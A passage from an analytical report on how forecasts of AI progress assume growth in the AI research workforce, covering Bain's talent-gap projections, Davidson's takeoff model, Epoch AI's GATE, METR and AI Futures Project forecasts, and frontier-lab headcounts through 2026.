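The consultancy Bain & Company published a similar forecast in March 2025, titled *Widening talent gap threatens executives' AI ambitions*. It reported that AI job postings had grown 21% a year since 2019 and pay for AI skills 11% a year, and predicted that the resulting shortage would last through at least 2027.

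| Country | People available in 2027 | Jobs in 2027 | Share of jobs unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Under 645,000 | Up to 1.3 million or more | About 50% |
| India | 1.2 million | 2.3 million | About 48% |
| Germany | 62,000 | 190,000–219,000 | About 70% |
| United Kingdom | 105,000 | Up to 255,000 | Up to 59% |
| Australia | 84,000 | Up to 146,000 | Up to 42% |

Storyboard18's *AI job market to boom with 2.3 million jobs expected by 2027* (2025) gives Bain's yearly figures for India's AI talent pool: 800,000 in 2024, 940,000 in 2025 and up to 1.08 million in 2026. Bain projects 1.2 million for 2027, so the pool gains a similar number of people each year and its growth rate falls from about 18% to 11%. Bain expects this slowdown even though its own pay figures show a strong and growing incentive to join.

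The forecast is for 2027, so it can't be scored yet. *Here's what the 2025 R&D job market actually looks like* (Buntz, 2025) described the American market for AI and data jobs in December 2025 as still large but cooling, which is an early sign of weaker demand. Even in 2027, employment figures won't show whether the forecast was right, for the same reason as with McKinsey. A fair test would look at whether vacancies for AI jobs stay open unusually long and whether pay keeps rising much faster than in other occupations.

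Defenders of these forecasts can fairly reply that higher wages can take years to close the gap. A master's degree in computer science usually takes two to three years after a first degree, and a doctorate takes longer. If demand jumps today, employers can only compete for people who are already trained, and higher pay will mostly move those people from one company to another. Bain reports that pay has risen 11% a year, which compounds to nearly 70% over five years, and this is what one would expect in such a period.

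The Bureau's pay data support this reply for one part of the market. Between May 2021 and May 2024, median pay for computer research scientists rose 56% at software publishers, from $152,940 to $237,990. It rose 10% in the federal government, 7% at universities and colleges, and 3% in computer systems design. The software publishers' figure covers few people, and a shift towards senior staff could have raised it. Still, such a large rise suggests a shortage of the researchers software companies most wanted, without a comparable shortage in the rest of the occupation.

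Employers can also widen the pool without waiting for graduates. In its 2010–20 edition, the Bureau wrote that most jobs for computer research scientists required a PhD, but it now lists a master's degree as the typical entry requirement. The change may partly reflect a new way of classifying jobs, but lowering entry requirements is a common way to end a shortage. Bain urges companies to widen the pool by retraining existing staff, and estimates that up to 700,000 people in the United States need retraining. If companies follow that advice, the gap will be smaller than Bain predicted, and nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the advice worked.

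These firms sell services tied to the shortage. Bain and McKinsey advise companies on adopting new technology and reorganising their staff, and TIBCO, which publicised McKinsey's number, sells data analytics software. TelecomTalk's *India's AI Sector Could Surpass 2.3 Million Job Openings by 2027* reports the Bain forecast and links to news that Bain had expanded a partnership with OpenAI to deliver AI services. A commercial interest doesn't make a forecast false, but a shortage forecast depends heavily on two growth rates that are hard to check. A firm that benefits from a large gap has little reason to look for assumptions that would shrink it.

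### Broader groups and slower growth than at the frontier labs

Both kinds of projection cover far more people than AI researchers. Bain's supply projections for just five countries in 2027 total about 2.1 million people, more than the 1.6 million Interface counted worldwide in 2025 using an already loose definition. Bain expects at least 190,000 AI jobs in Germany, where Interface found just over 17,000 AI researchers and engineers. Definitions this wide are common in the industry. In its guide *From Hype to Hire*, Lightcast, which sells labour-market data, counts anyone who lists a single AI skill on an online profile as AI talent.

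The growth rates are also far lower than those at the frontier labs, where total staff doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. The Bureau's newest projection for research scientists is 2% a year, and its projection for data scientists, one of the fastest-growing occupations on its list, is 3%. McKinsey's demand path grew 11–12% a year. Bain's rate is the highest, at 21%, but it is for job postings rather than employment.

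A small part of a broad group can grow very fast while the group as a whole grows slowly. If the frontier labs employed 3,000 researchers in the United States and doubled that number in a year, Bain's American talent pool would grow by less than 0.5%. The Bureau's count of research scientists would rise by about 7% if employers reported all the new staff under that title. The count fell in 2025, so either employers report most of these researchers under other titles or job losses elsewhere in the occupation offset the hiring.

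## What researcher growth do models of accelerating AI progress assume for the whole field?

Models of accelerating AI progress that cover the whole field assume much faster growth in research than official statisticians do, but much slower growth than at frontier labs. In the model with the most explicit rates, human input to AI software research grows 22% a year at first and 28% a year later, compared with the Bureau's 2% and METR's doubling. But few of these models count people. Some measure research in dollars, and others use past researcher numbers only to estimate how productive research is.

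### Human research input in Davidson's model

The 22% and 28% come from Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The model tracks the efficiency of AI software, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the money spent on the largest training run. Human researchers affect software efficiency through software R&D and computing power per dollar through hardware R&D, which here means all semiconductor research.

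Both kinds of research grow faster after "wake-up", Davidson's term for the point when governments, investors and technology companies recognise how much advanced AI could be worth. In a summary published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks.

| Human input | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up | Values after wake-up that would not surprise Davidson |
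|---|---|---|---|
| Software R&D | 20% (1.22x per year) | 25% (1.28x per year) | 15–40% |
| Hardware R&D | 4–5% (1.04–1.05x per year) | 17% (1.19x per year) | 8–35% |

The percentages are continuous growth rates, which compound at every moment, so a rate of 25% multiplies the input by e^0.25, or 1.28, over a year. METR's yearly doubling is a continuous rate of 69%.

Davidson measures these inputs in inflation-adjusted dollars and specifies no share of the world's workforce. But he describes the software input as the number of human software workers in his equations and as human labour in the summary. Spending and headcount grow at the same rate only if spending per researcher stays constant. If spending grew 1.28x a year while researchers' pay rose 5% a year faster than inflation, headcount would grow only 1.22x a year.

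He gives a headcount only in a side calculation, where he guesses that 20,000 good researchers work on AI software, about 20 times DeepMind's staff. If software efficiency doubles every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He then supposes that a doubling will take 100 times as much work by the time AI can do every cognitive task, which corresponds to research growing at 23% for 20 years.

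### Where the growth rates come from

The 20% for software comes from counts of paper authors. Tamay Besiroglu counted the distinct authors in three subfields of machine learning and multiplied the number in each country by the average salary of scientists there. After adjusting for inflation, Davidson gets growth rates for 2012–2020 of 20% in computer vision, 36% in natural language processing and 42% in research on graphs (networks of linked data).

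He chose the lowest of the three because all of them seemed high to him and his measure of software progress also came from computer vision. He doubts that the number of distinct authors closely follows the number of full-time researchers. The salary weights are meant to adjust for quality, but they can't reflect that the newcomers within each country are mostly young.

The 25% growth rate after wake-up is a judgement. Davidson expects strong demand to keep software research growing at least as fast as before. He also thinks it can grow faster than chip research because it starts smaller, at perhaps $10–20 billion a year compared with $70 billion for chip research.

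For hardware he looked for earlier cases in which governments or companies had strong reasons to expand research quickly.

| Research spending | Period | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| US defence R&D | 1950–1962 | 15% |
| US civilian R&D | 1950–1966 | 17% |
| US space R&D | 1954–1966 | 36% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | 2016–2021 | 19% |
| ASML (chip-making machines) | 2016–2021 | 17% |
| TSMC (chip manufacturing) | Recent years | 4–5% |

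The space programme grew fastest, but from a small base. A single company can also hire from its rivals, but an entire industry can't, so the figures for Nvidia and ASML are probably too high for the field. But Davidson notes that the number of papers on covid-19 rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. He doubts that the new authors contributed as much as established experts, but the episode made him more confident that scientists can change fields quickly. He calls his estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", which seems fair. The precedents make 17% believable without ruling out 10% or 30%.

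### Ceilings and delays

Hardware R&D in the model grows until it reaches 3% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. That 3% was about $2.5 trillion when Davidson wrote, 35 times what the industry spent on chip research. He set this ceiling by scaling up the chip industry's ratio of research to revenue and halving the result, because the world spends only about $2 trillion a year on R&D of every kind. Open Philanthropy's summary gives a lower ceiling of 1%. At 17% growth, spending would reach the lower ceiling in about 15 years and the higher one in about 21, so neither would matter much if takeoff lasted only a few years.

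Davidson sets no matching ceiling where he chooses the software rate. The summary, however, caps the share of the world's compute that runs AI software researchers at about 20%, which limits AI's own part in the work.

Faster hiring affects hardware only after a long delay, because progress in the model depends on all the research done so far. After decades of 5% annual growth in spending, the accumulated total is about 20 times one year's spending. If spending then starts to grow at 17% a year, the extra research makes little difference at first, and the total's growth rate takes about eight years to reach 10%. In software the delay hardly matters, because the growth rate of spending rises only from 20% to 25%.

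### Objections to Davidson's inputs

Davidson himself raises the absence of a sudden jump at wake-up as a weakness. If companies came to believe that AI was worth trillions of dollars, they might double their research budgets within a year or two and then return to steadier growth. Such a jump would shorten the delay in hardware considerably. He replies that the research sector might be unable to use so much money productively, since the model is supposed to count research adjusted for quality.

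It also matters which hardware research Davidson counts. All research on computing and electronics comes to about $400 billion a year, which would leave less room for growth before the ceiling. Research on AI chips alone is a far smaller category and has probably grown faster. Davidson thinks the narrow category matters more over a few years and the broad one over decades. His middle choice may therefore understate hardware progress early on and overstate it later.

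The date of wake-up can also shift when it shouldn't. The model's code calculates the difficulty of early automation from two numbers: the compute needed to automate every task, and the gap between that and the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks. If a user raises the compute needed for full automation a thousandfold and leaves the 20% mark where it was, the code makes the 6% mark easier to reach. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, even though the user hasn't changed any assumption about early AI. This matters little for software labour, because wake-up adds only five percentage points to its growth, but hardware research would start its much larger acceleration too soon.

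Human input substantially affects the model's results. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, with Davidson's best-guess values, takeoff would last about 12 years if only human investment drove it, and about 5 years once AI also does research. Human and AI contributions multiply, so if rising human investment doubles research input and automation doubles it again, the total quadruples.

### GATE: research as a spending decision

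Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the world economy, has no assumed path for the number of researchers. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware R&D and software R&D, choosing the mix that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. Research grows when the planner expects it to pay off. Software efficiency, S, then improves according to

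S′/S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

Here I is annual spending on software R&D, and θ is a constant that makes the model match the current pace of progress. The exponent φ plays the same role as β in METR's equation, and λ sets how strongly progress responds to spending.

Epoch AI gets the default value of λ, 0.14, by multiplying two estimates. The first, 0.4, is how strongly progress responded to human labour in the development of the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good data. The second, 0.35, is how strongly research labour responds to money. At 0.35, doubling the budget buys only 27% more labour, presumably because much of the money goes into higher pay for the same people. Doubling the software budget therefore speeds up progress by only about 10%, and doubling the pace of progress would take about 140 times the money.

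The default λ of 0.35 is the closest thing in *GATE* to a shortage of researchers. It stays fixed throughout a simulation, even once AI could do the research and money would no longer be needed to attract scarce people. This low default is hard to square with Epoch AI's choice of investment as the input, which it made partly because automation will reduce the need for human labour. It probably makes research respond too weakly to money in the later years. Users can raise λ as high as 1.

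Other limits on research come from outside the labour market. The planner's spending on all five uses can't exceed the world's output. Returns also shrink as software approaches a maximum efficiency, which users can set from 50 to 100 million times the 2025 level. The model's labour force only produces goods and services, and researchers aren't drawn from it, so the planner can expand research without taking people from other jobs.

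An optional setting reduces research spending further by making the planner underestimate what research achieves. At its default value, the planner acts as if only an eighth of each research dollar counted. The setting reflects that other companies can copy a discovery, so the company that paid for it receives only part of the benefit and has less reason to invest. Without the setting, the planner counts the full benefit and would probably spend more than real companies do.

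The calculation uses the number of researchers only once, to set the starting budget. Epoch AI started from a count of about 20,000 machine-learning authors in 2019, guessed that there were now 50,000 researchers, and multiplied by $100,000 per researcher to get $5 billion a year. The document also gives the starting budget as $10 billion in one place. Using that figure would make each later budget only about 9% less effective, because θ adjusts so that progress starts at the same pace either way.

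The main objection to this approach is that it assumes a single planner, while real AI companies compete, and a race could lead them to spend more on research than a planner would. Epoch AI acknowledges this and says the alternative was to make arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. The model also leaves out wages, so it can't show whether rising pay would slow hiring. Because it forecasts research budgets, testing it against actual hiring requires a further assumption about what each researcher costs.

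### How past researcher growth determines r

Davidson's model also depends on the return to research, written r in takeoff models, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

For efficiency, Davidson uses an OpenAI finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months, which is a growth rate of 52%. Dividing by 20% gives 2.6, which he rounds to 2.5. He then halves this to 1.25 because progress on image recognition is easy to measure, and he expects slower progress towards a kind of AI that nobody has yet built.

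The table shows how much an error in the estimate of past workforce growth changes r. Efficiency growth stays at 52%, and only the growth of research input varies.

| Past growth of research input | r from image recognition | r after halving |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 20% (computer vision) | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 26% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 36% (natural language processing) | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 42% (graphs) | 1.2 | 0.6 |

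After halving, r falls below 1 if research input grew faster than 26% a year, as it did in two of Besiroglu's three subfields. Davidson says he would probably have used a lower r if he had started from the 42% figure. He also points out that software for graphs may have improved twice as fast as software for images, in which case r would be the same in both. Using Element AI's conference counts would instead raise r to about 5 before halving, but the growth rate they give, 11% a year, is probably too low.

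The formula should also use the growth rate of all research done so far, but Besiroglu's figures give the growth rate of each year's research. If yearly research had grown at 10% before 2012 and at 20% from 2012 to 2020, for example, the accumulated total would have grown at only about 14% a year over those eight years, and r before halving would be 3.8 instead of 2.6. Davidson mentions this difference as a reason to think the true growth rate is lower than the measured one.

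Two papers from the research organisation Forethought extend the calculation. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare growth in software efficiency in several areas with growth in the number of human researchers. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a system of a given quality fell to one eighteenth of its 2012 level by 2017. They estimate that efficiency doubled every 15 months, a continuously compounded rate of 55% a year. On that evidence, r is above 1 unless the number of researchers grew by more than 74% a year. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

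Eth and Davidson mainly measure how much more efficiently AI systems do existing tasks. New abilities, such as those gained when OpenAI turned a text predictor into ChatGPT, are harder to measure, so Eth and Davidson's figures may understate progress and therefore r.

Growth in compute has the opposite effect and inflates r, as it may inflate Chan and colleagues' exponent on labour. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, lower r for this reason. They then raise it to allow for AI researchers, unlike human researchers on average, becoming more capable as software improves. Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

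### Why the value 1 matters

Once AI systems do all the research, better software directly increases the amount of research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. Davidson illustrates this with a fixed number of chips running 1,000 AI researchers, who need a year to double all the research done so far. Doubling it again takes twice as much work. If r is above 1, software efficiency has more than doubled by then, so the chips can run more than 2,000 researchers, who finish in less than a year, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, the chips run fewer than 2,000 researchers, who need more than a year, and progress slows down.

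In Davidson and Houlden's formula, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Here p is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, and lower if they get in each other's way or run short of compute. If p is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take just under two years when r is 1.25. They take about seven years when r is 0.62, the halved figure based on the 42% growth rate. The two cases differ only in the estimate of how fast research input grew between 2012 and 2020.

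In practice r falls as software approaches its limits, so an acceleration can't continue indefinitely. Davidson and Houlden place those limits between a million and 10^16 times the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research. They estimate a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first once such an AI exists, and a similar chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year.

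The first of these chances depends heavily on the researcher count. Davidson and Houlden assume a log-uniform distribution for r across their range, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1. If research input grew a quarter faster than their evidence implies, every value of r would be a fifth lower and the chance would be 48%. If it grew a fifth more slowly, the chance would be 68%. Errors of this size are quite possible, given that Besiroglu's three subfields differ by a factor of two.

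Sceptics doubt that r alone determines whether progress accelerates, because fixed compute limits how many experiments AI researchers can run and training each new generation of systems could take months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both could speed up as software improves. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that such an acceleration would last beyond a tenfold gain in software. Past data can't settle this, because researchers have never worked for long without getting more compute. A high r estimated from that data is therefore weaker evidence about a world with fixed compute than the arithmetic suggests.

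### A measurement of the past and an assumption about the future

In Davidson's model, past growth of the research workforce determines r, and future growth determines how fast people will improve software before AI takes over. These two effects partly cancel out. With an r of 1.25 and future growth of 25%, software efficiency grows at 31%. A forecaster who believed the 42% figure for past growth would get an r of 0.62, but would probably also expect faster growth in future. Raising the 42% by the same proportion as Davidson raised his 20% gives 52.5%, and software efficiency then grows at about 32%.

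The cancellation fails if a forecaster changes only one of the two numbers. An r of 1.25 with future growth of 42% would make software efficiency grow at about 52%, while an r of 0.62 with future growth of 25% would make it grow at only about 16%. A modeller can easily make this mistake by updating the hiring forecast with recent data but keeping an old estimate of r.

The cancellation also ends when AI does all the research, because the calculation then depends only on r. In Davidson and Houlden's main model, research labour is proportional to the level of software.

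| Model | Unit of research labour | Assumed growth | Ceiling | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, software R&D | Dollars after inflation, treated as human labour | 20%, then 25% after wake-up | – | Author counts weighted by salary; judgement |
| Davidson, hardware R&D | Dollars after inflation | 4–5%, then 17% after wake-up | 3% of gross world product; 1% in the summary | Chip industry spending; postwar US research; chip companies |
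| *GATE* | Dollars of R&D investment | None set; the planner chooses | World output, shared with all other spending | Starting budget from 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each |
| Eth and Davidson | Number of human researchers, past only | None for human researchers after full automation | – | Past growth in the number of researchers |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI research labour, proportional to software efficiency | Follows software progress | Software efficiency 10^6 to 10^16 times its level at full automation | r from past growth in research input, with adjustments |

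## What researcher growth do forecasts of automated AI research assume at the leading company?

Some forecasts follow the company with the most capable models instead of the whole field, because that company will probably automate its own research first. Davidson expects human input to AI software research to grow 22–28% a year across the field. METR assumes much faster growth at the leading company until 2029, with the number of researchers doubling every year, and much slower growth of 10% a year afterwards.

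METR's note simplifies a model from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, describes its plot in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety research podcast. A fictional company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027, and superintelligence follows about a year after it fully automates coding. The group has twice revised its assumption about the leading company's human staff since publishing the scenario.

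### A slowdown only if AI falls short

In *Timelines Forecast*, the forecast behind the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that the company could run in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its compute. One of their two methods extends the trend in how long a task AI can complete. The other estimates when AI will master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds time for each ability it would still lack.

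The workforce assumption is one of several adjustments to the benchmark method. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the number of human researchers to grow more slowly if no superhuman coder exists by about 2028. For simplicity, they halved the part of progress that people drive instead of choosing a growth rate for staff before or after that date.

AI would already be doing some of the research by then, so they also had to decide how much the total would fall. Let v be the speed of progress with AI's help, where 1 is the speed of people working alone. If AI makes each person more productive by a fixed factor, halving the human part halves the total, to 0.5v. If AI makes a separate contribution of its own, the total falls only by what the people lose, to v − 0.5. Lifland and Jurkovic took the geometric mean of these two results:

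new speed = √(0.5v · (v − 0.5))

The speed halves when v is 1 and falls by 39%, to 1.22, when v is 2. The loss never drops below 29%, however large v becomes. Slower hiring would therefore reduce the company's progress by more than a quarter even if AI did nearly all the work, which is believable only if the remaining human work delays everything else.

A conditional slowdown is more realistic than one with a fixed date, because a company whose AI disappoints will find it harder to raise money. Lifland and Jurkovic make this argument for compute. They halve its growth from 2029 because companies may be unable to keep increasing their investment without a superhuman coder. They give no separate reason for slowing staff growth, or for slowing it a year earlier.

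The *AI 2027* model assumed no growth in staff after the superhuman coder. Lifland explains in the AXRP interview that the forecasters estimated how long the company's existing researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI's help, and divided that time by the speed-up from AI. In his example, three years of human work at five times the speed takes about seven months. Few companies could hire enough people in seven months to change that result much.

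### From a halving to a path for labour

In May 2025 Lifland replaced the halving with an explicit path for labour growth. The revised model combines labour and compute into research effort. Like Davidson's model, it assumes that each doubling of cumulative effort produces the same amount of progress.

Under this assumption, a slowdown in hiring takes effect gradually. Suppose effort depends only on staff, and the number of staff has doubled every year for a long time, so accumulated effort has also doubled every year. If staff growth then drops to 10% a year, the next three doublings of accumulated effort take about 1.4, 2.3 and 3.5 years. Halving the speed, as in the April version, would make each doubling take two years. The revised method therefore has a smaller effect than the April version just after a slowdown, but a larger one several years later.

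The appendix that announced the revision doesn't include the new growth rates. It reports that they left the task-length method's median forecast unchanged and delayed the benchmark method's by four months.

The second revision came in December with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which projects slower growth than before in the leading company's staff and compute. Together, these two changes delay the forecast by about a year. The announcement refers readers to the model's website for the yearly figures. In a reply to a reader, forecasters at the AI Futures Project said that the growth of compute and human labour keeps slowing the further ahead they project.

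They gave this as one reason they are most uncertain about late dates. If automating research needs twice as much labour as expected, a company that doubles its staff every year needs one more year to supply it, while a company that grows its staff by 10% a year needs seven. The same error therefore moves a forecast for the 2030s much further than one for 2028.

The December model also changed the assumed effect of additional staff. It separates coding, which includes building and running experiments, from research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The speed-up from adding coders is roughly the square root of the increase in their number, so four times as many coders achieve about as much as the original ones working twice as fast. Lifland recalls that in the model even unlimited coding labour would speed up software progress only about 15-fold, because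 taste and compute for experiments would still be scarce.

Forecasts from mid-2026 still relied on the December path. In the AI Futures Project's second-quarter update, one of the three forecasters called the model's input series "somewhat rough" and noted that they had not changed since December, although he had since raised his expectations for companies' investment in AI. If investment limits hiring, those higher expectations are a reason to move the slowdown later.

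### Forecasts without a workforce path

The same update introduces a much simpler method that does not include workforce size. It extends the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, puts present uplift at 2x. He estimates that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of 20x. Going from 2x to 20x raises that part from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

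Extending the trend this way implicitly assumes that staff and compute will keep growing about as fast as they did while the trend was forming. That is reasonable for a 21-month extrapolation, which ends in 2028, before METR's slowdown begins. A forecaster who thought uplift doubled every 15 months would have much less reason to assume it, because their extrapolation would run into the early 2030s.

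*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves researchers out for a different reason. In its main equation, algorithmic progress depends on how advanced the algorithms already are and on the compute available for research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the level of the algorithms and E is research compute. The exponent β plays the same role as in METR's equation, and λ sets how strongly progress responds to compute. Leaving out labour is justified if compute is the main bottleneck, and it makes the link between compute growth and AI progress easier to calculate. An appendix adds a term for human researchers.

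But past data can't easily show that researchers don't matter, because companies added researchers and compute at the same time. If an equation includes only compute, its estimate of compute's effect will include some of what the new researchers contributed. Its forecasts of progress will then be too low if compute growth slows while hiring continues, and too high if hiring slows first.

### METR's path to 2035

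Thomas Kwa's METR note is the most explicit of these forecasts about labour. He doesn't say whose labour he means, but the model he simplified follows the leading company, so he probably means that company's. The table shows his path, as a multiple of staff at the start of 2026, next to two alternatives. In one, staff triple every year until 2029, a pace Lifland mentions for Anthropic. In the other, the continuous growth rate halves in 2028, so staff grow 41% a year instead of doubling.

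| Start of year | METR: doubling until 2029, then 10% | Tripling until 2029, then 10% | Doubling until 2028, then 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2027 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2028 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 2029 | 8 | 27 | 5.7 |
| 2030 | 8.8 | 29.7 | 8 |
| 2031 | 9.7 | 32.7 | 11.3 |
| 2032 | 10.6 | 35.9 | 16 |
| 2033 | 11.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| 2034 | 12.9 | 43.5 | 32 |
| 2035 | 14.2 | 47.8 | 45.3 |

The growth rate after the slowdown can matter more than the date of the slowdown. Staff growth in the last column slows a year earlier than METR's, but the staff overtakes METR's by 2031 and is three times as large by 2035. It also ends up close in size to the staff that tripled for three years and then almost stopped growing.

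METR's path includes yearly doublings, but its staff growth from 2026 to 2035 averages only 34% a year. Davidson's 28% a year for the whole field would lead to 9.2 times the 2026 level by 2035, about a third less than METR's path. The two differ much more in the early years. By 2029, METR's staff have grown eightfold, while Davidson's input has only about doubled.

Kwa assumes that compute growth slows much more gradually than labour growth. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, and its annual growth factor then declines slowly from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058. By 2035 the company would have roughly 1,000 times its 2026 compute but only 14 times its staff, or about 70 times as much compute per person. Kwa says his compute path agrees with Epoch AI's estimates in the near term and approximates the AI Futures Model later, but he cites no estimate for labour.

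The note lists three deliberately conservative assumptions, such as never letting AI automate all of the research. The labour slowdown isn't on the list, so Kwa probably intended it as a realistic guess. He writes that for AI progress to stall, compute and labour would have to grow more slowly around 2030, there would have to be no breakthroughs in how AI systems are designed, and the companies would have to run out of useful new things to spend resources on. His own forecast includes a sharp slowdown in labour but still reaches 99% automation in 2032.

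METR's slowdown happens in 2029 however well AI is doing, unlike the one in *Timelines Forecast*. Human labour follows the same path in all of Kwa's simulations, whether research is automated quickly or slowly. In reality, a company with very successful AI could afford to hire many more people, though it might no longer need them, while one with disappointing AI might have to stop hiring well before 2029.

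### Reasons to expect a slowdown by 2029

The AI Futures Project's forecasts exclude deliberate slowdowns, such as government limits on AI development, so staff growth has to slow for economic or practical reasons. Of the AI Futures Model's four limits (chips, investment, recruiting and energy), only recruiting concerns people directly.

Investment has the best data. When the model came out, a frontier company's yearly revenue was around $20 billion and growing 4.1x a year, according to an Epoch AI dataset that the forecasters cite. At that pace, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's annual output, around the end of 2031. Revenue growth therefore has to slow within about six years unless AI transforms the whole economy, and investors can't keep multiplying their spending forever.

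A company could still have enough money for researchers through 2029 despite investors' limits. Suppose it starts 2026 with $20 billion in revenue and 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each, or 5% of revenue in total. If revenue and staff both double every year, the share stays at 5%. If revenue keeps growing 4.1x a year, the company could double both the number of researchers and the pay of each one every year, and the share would still fall slightly. Investors' limits are therefore a better reason to expect compute growth to slow than to expect staff growth to slow.

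A shortage of chips or energy could reduce hiring indirectly, since additional researchers are worth less when more people share the same machines. That may well happen at some companies, but it can't explain METR's path, in which compute per person keeps rising.

The argument from recruiting has the least data behind it. The announcement of the AI Futures Model mentions recruiting pipelines but gives no figure for how many people a company can find, interview and train. Fast growth is disruptive. If a company doubles its research staff in a year while 10% of the existing staff leave, 55% of its researchers at the end of the year are newcomers, whether it started with 1,000 researchers or 4,000. There is no obvious reason why a company that has coped with this for several years would stop coping in 2029, unless it can't find enough suitable candidates.

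In the AXRP interview, Lifland says that Anthropic's research staff has been "maybe 3x-ing", a figure he gives from memory, and that such growth couldn't last into the 2030s. A group of 1,000 that triples every year would pass two million in 2033, which is more than the AI workforce as Interface loosely defines it. Tripling must therefore end by then, but this doesn't show that growth will fall to 10%, or that it will do so in 2029.

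Lifland also refers to "quality-adjusted" researchers, which suggests a slowdown that headcount would not show. In the mid-2026 update, his median estimate is that the best researcher at a leading company gets about four times as much value from the same experiments as a typical one. He has based such estimates mainly on surveys. If a company has already hired most of the best people, later recruits will add less. For example, a company that doubles its staff with people half as productive as the existing ones gets only 50% more research.

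### A few thousand people in a workforce of millions

The main argument against a slowdown in 2029 is that the leading companies are still tiny compared with the workforce they can hire from. A company that grew from 1,000 researchers to 8,000 by 2029 would employ 0.5% of the 1.6 million people whom Interface counted in 2025. It could also retrain people from outside AI, such as physicists, mathematicians and experienced software engineers. The surge of scientists into covid-19 research suggests that many of them could switch within months if the pay were high enough. A single company can also hire from its rivals.

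How long this argument holds depends on how selective the companies are. The frontier labs together employ about 1% of the people who do AI research or build modern AI systems. If their research staff doubled every year and the whole field grew 22% a year, Davidson's rate before wake-up, the labs' share would reach 4.4% in 2029, 12% in 2031 and about 85% in 2035. On these figures, the supply of people is no reason to expect a slowdown in 2029, but it is a strong reason to expect one by the early 2030s.

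If only one AI researcher in ten meets the labs' standards, the labs would already employ 10% of the suitable people in 2026 and 44% in 2029, and would run out of them during 2030. A slowdown around 2029 would then be quite likely, because many of the remaining candidates would prefer to stay at universities, at other companies or in countries where the labs have no offices. The case for METR's date therefore depends less on the total number of technology workers than on the fraction the labs would hire, and none of these forecasts reports an estimate of that fraction.

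The labs could respond by lowering their standards, as employers in other occupations have done when workers were scarce. The AI Futures Model's distinction between coding and research taste suggests that this would help only somewhat. Technology companies employ many people who could build and run experiments at an AI lab after some training. But adding coders brings weak returns, and in these forecasts AI takes over coding first. People who can choose good experiments are probably much scarcer, and a large technology workforce is only weak evidence that the labs could find thousands more of them.

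## How fast have frontier labs hired, and how did projections of their staff fare?

Total staff at two of the three best-known frontier labs has grown at least as fast as METR's yearly doubling. Anthropic's headcount rose about 2.7x a year between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and OpenAI's has roughly doubled each year since late 2023. Google DeepMind has probably grown more slowly, though recent data are scarce. It is much less clear how many of the new employees do research, which is the number needed for the models.

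### Headcount since 2023

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 | – |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | – |
| End of 2024 | – | about 940 | – |
| September 2025 | 7,400, or less than half that | 2,300, or about 2,000 | 6,700 |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | – | – |
| September 30, 2026 | – | about 5,300 | – |
| End of 2026 (plan) | about 8,000 | – | – |

The 2023 figures come from Pasricha's article *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* in the technology publication The Information. Many AI start-ups hired rapidly that year. Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, grew from 150 people to 275.

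The best recent data is for Anthropic, which had to describe its business to investors before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the filing, reports roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. That is a 5.6-fold increase in 21 months, or 2.7x a year.

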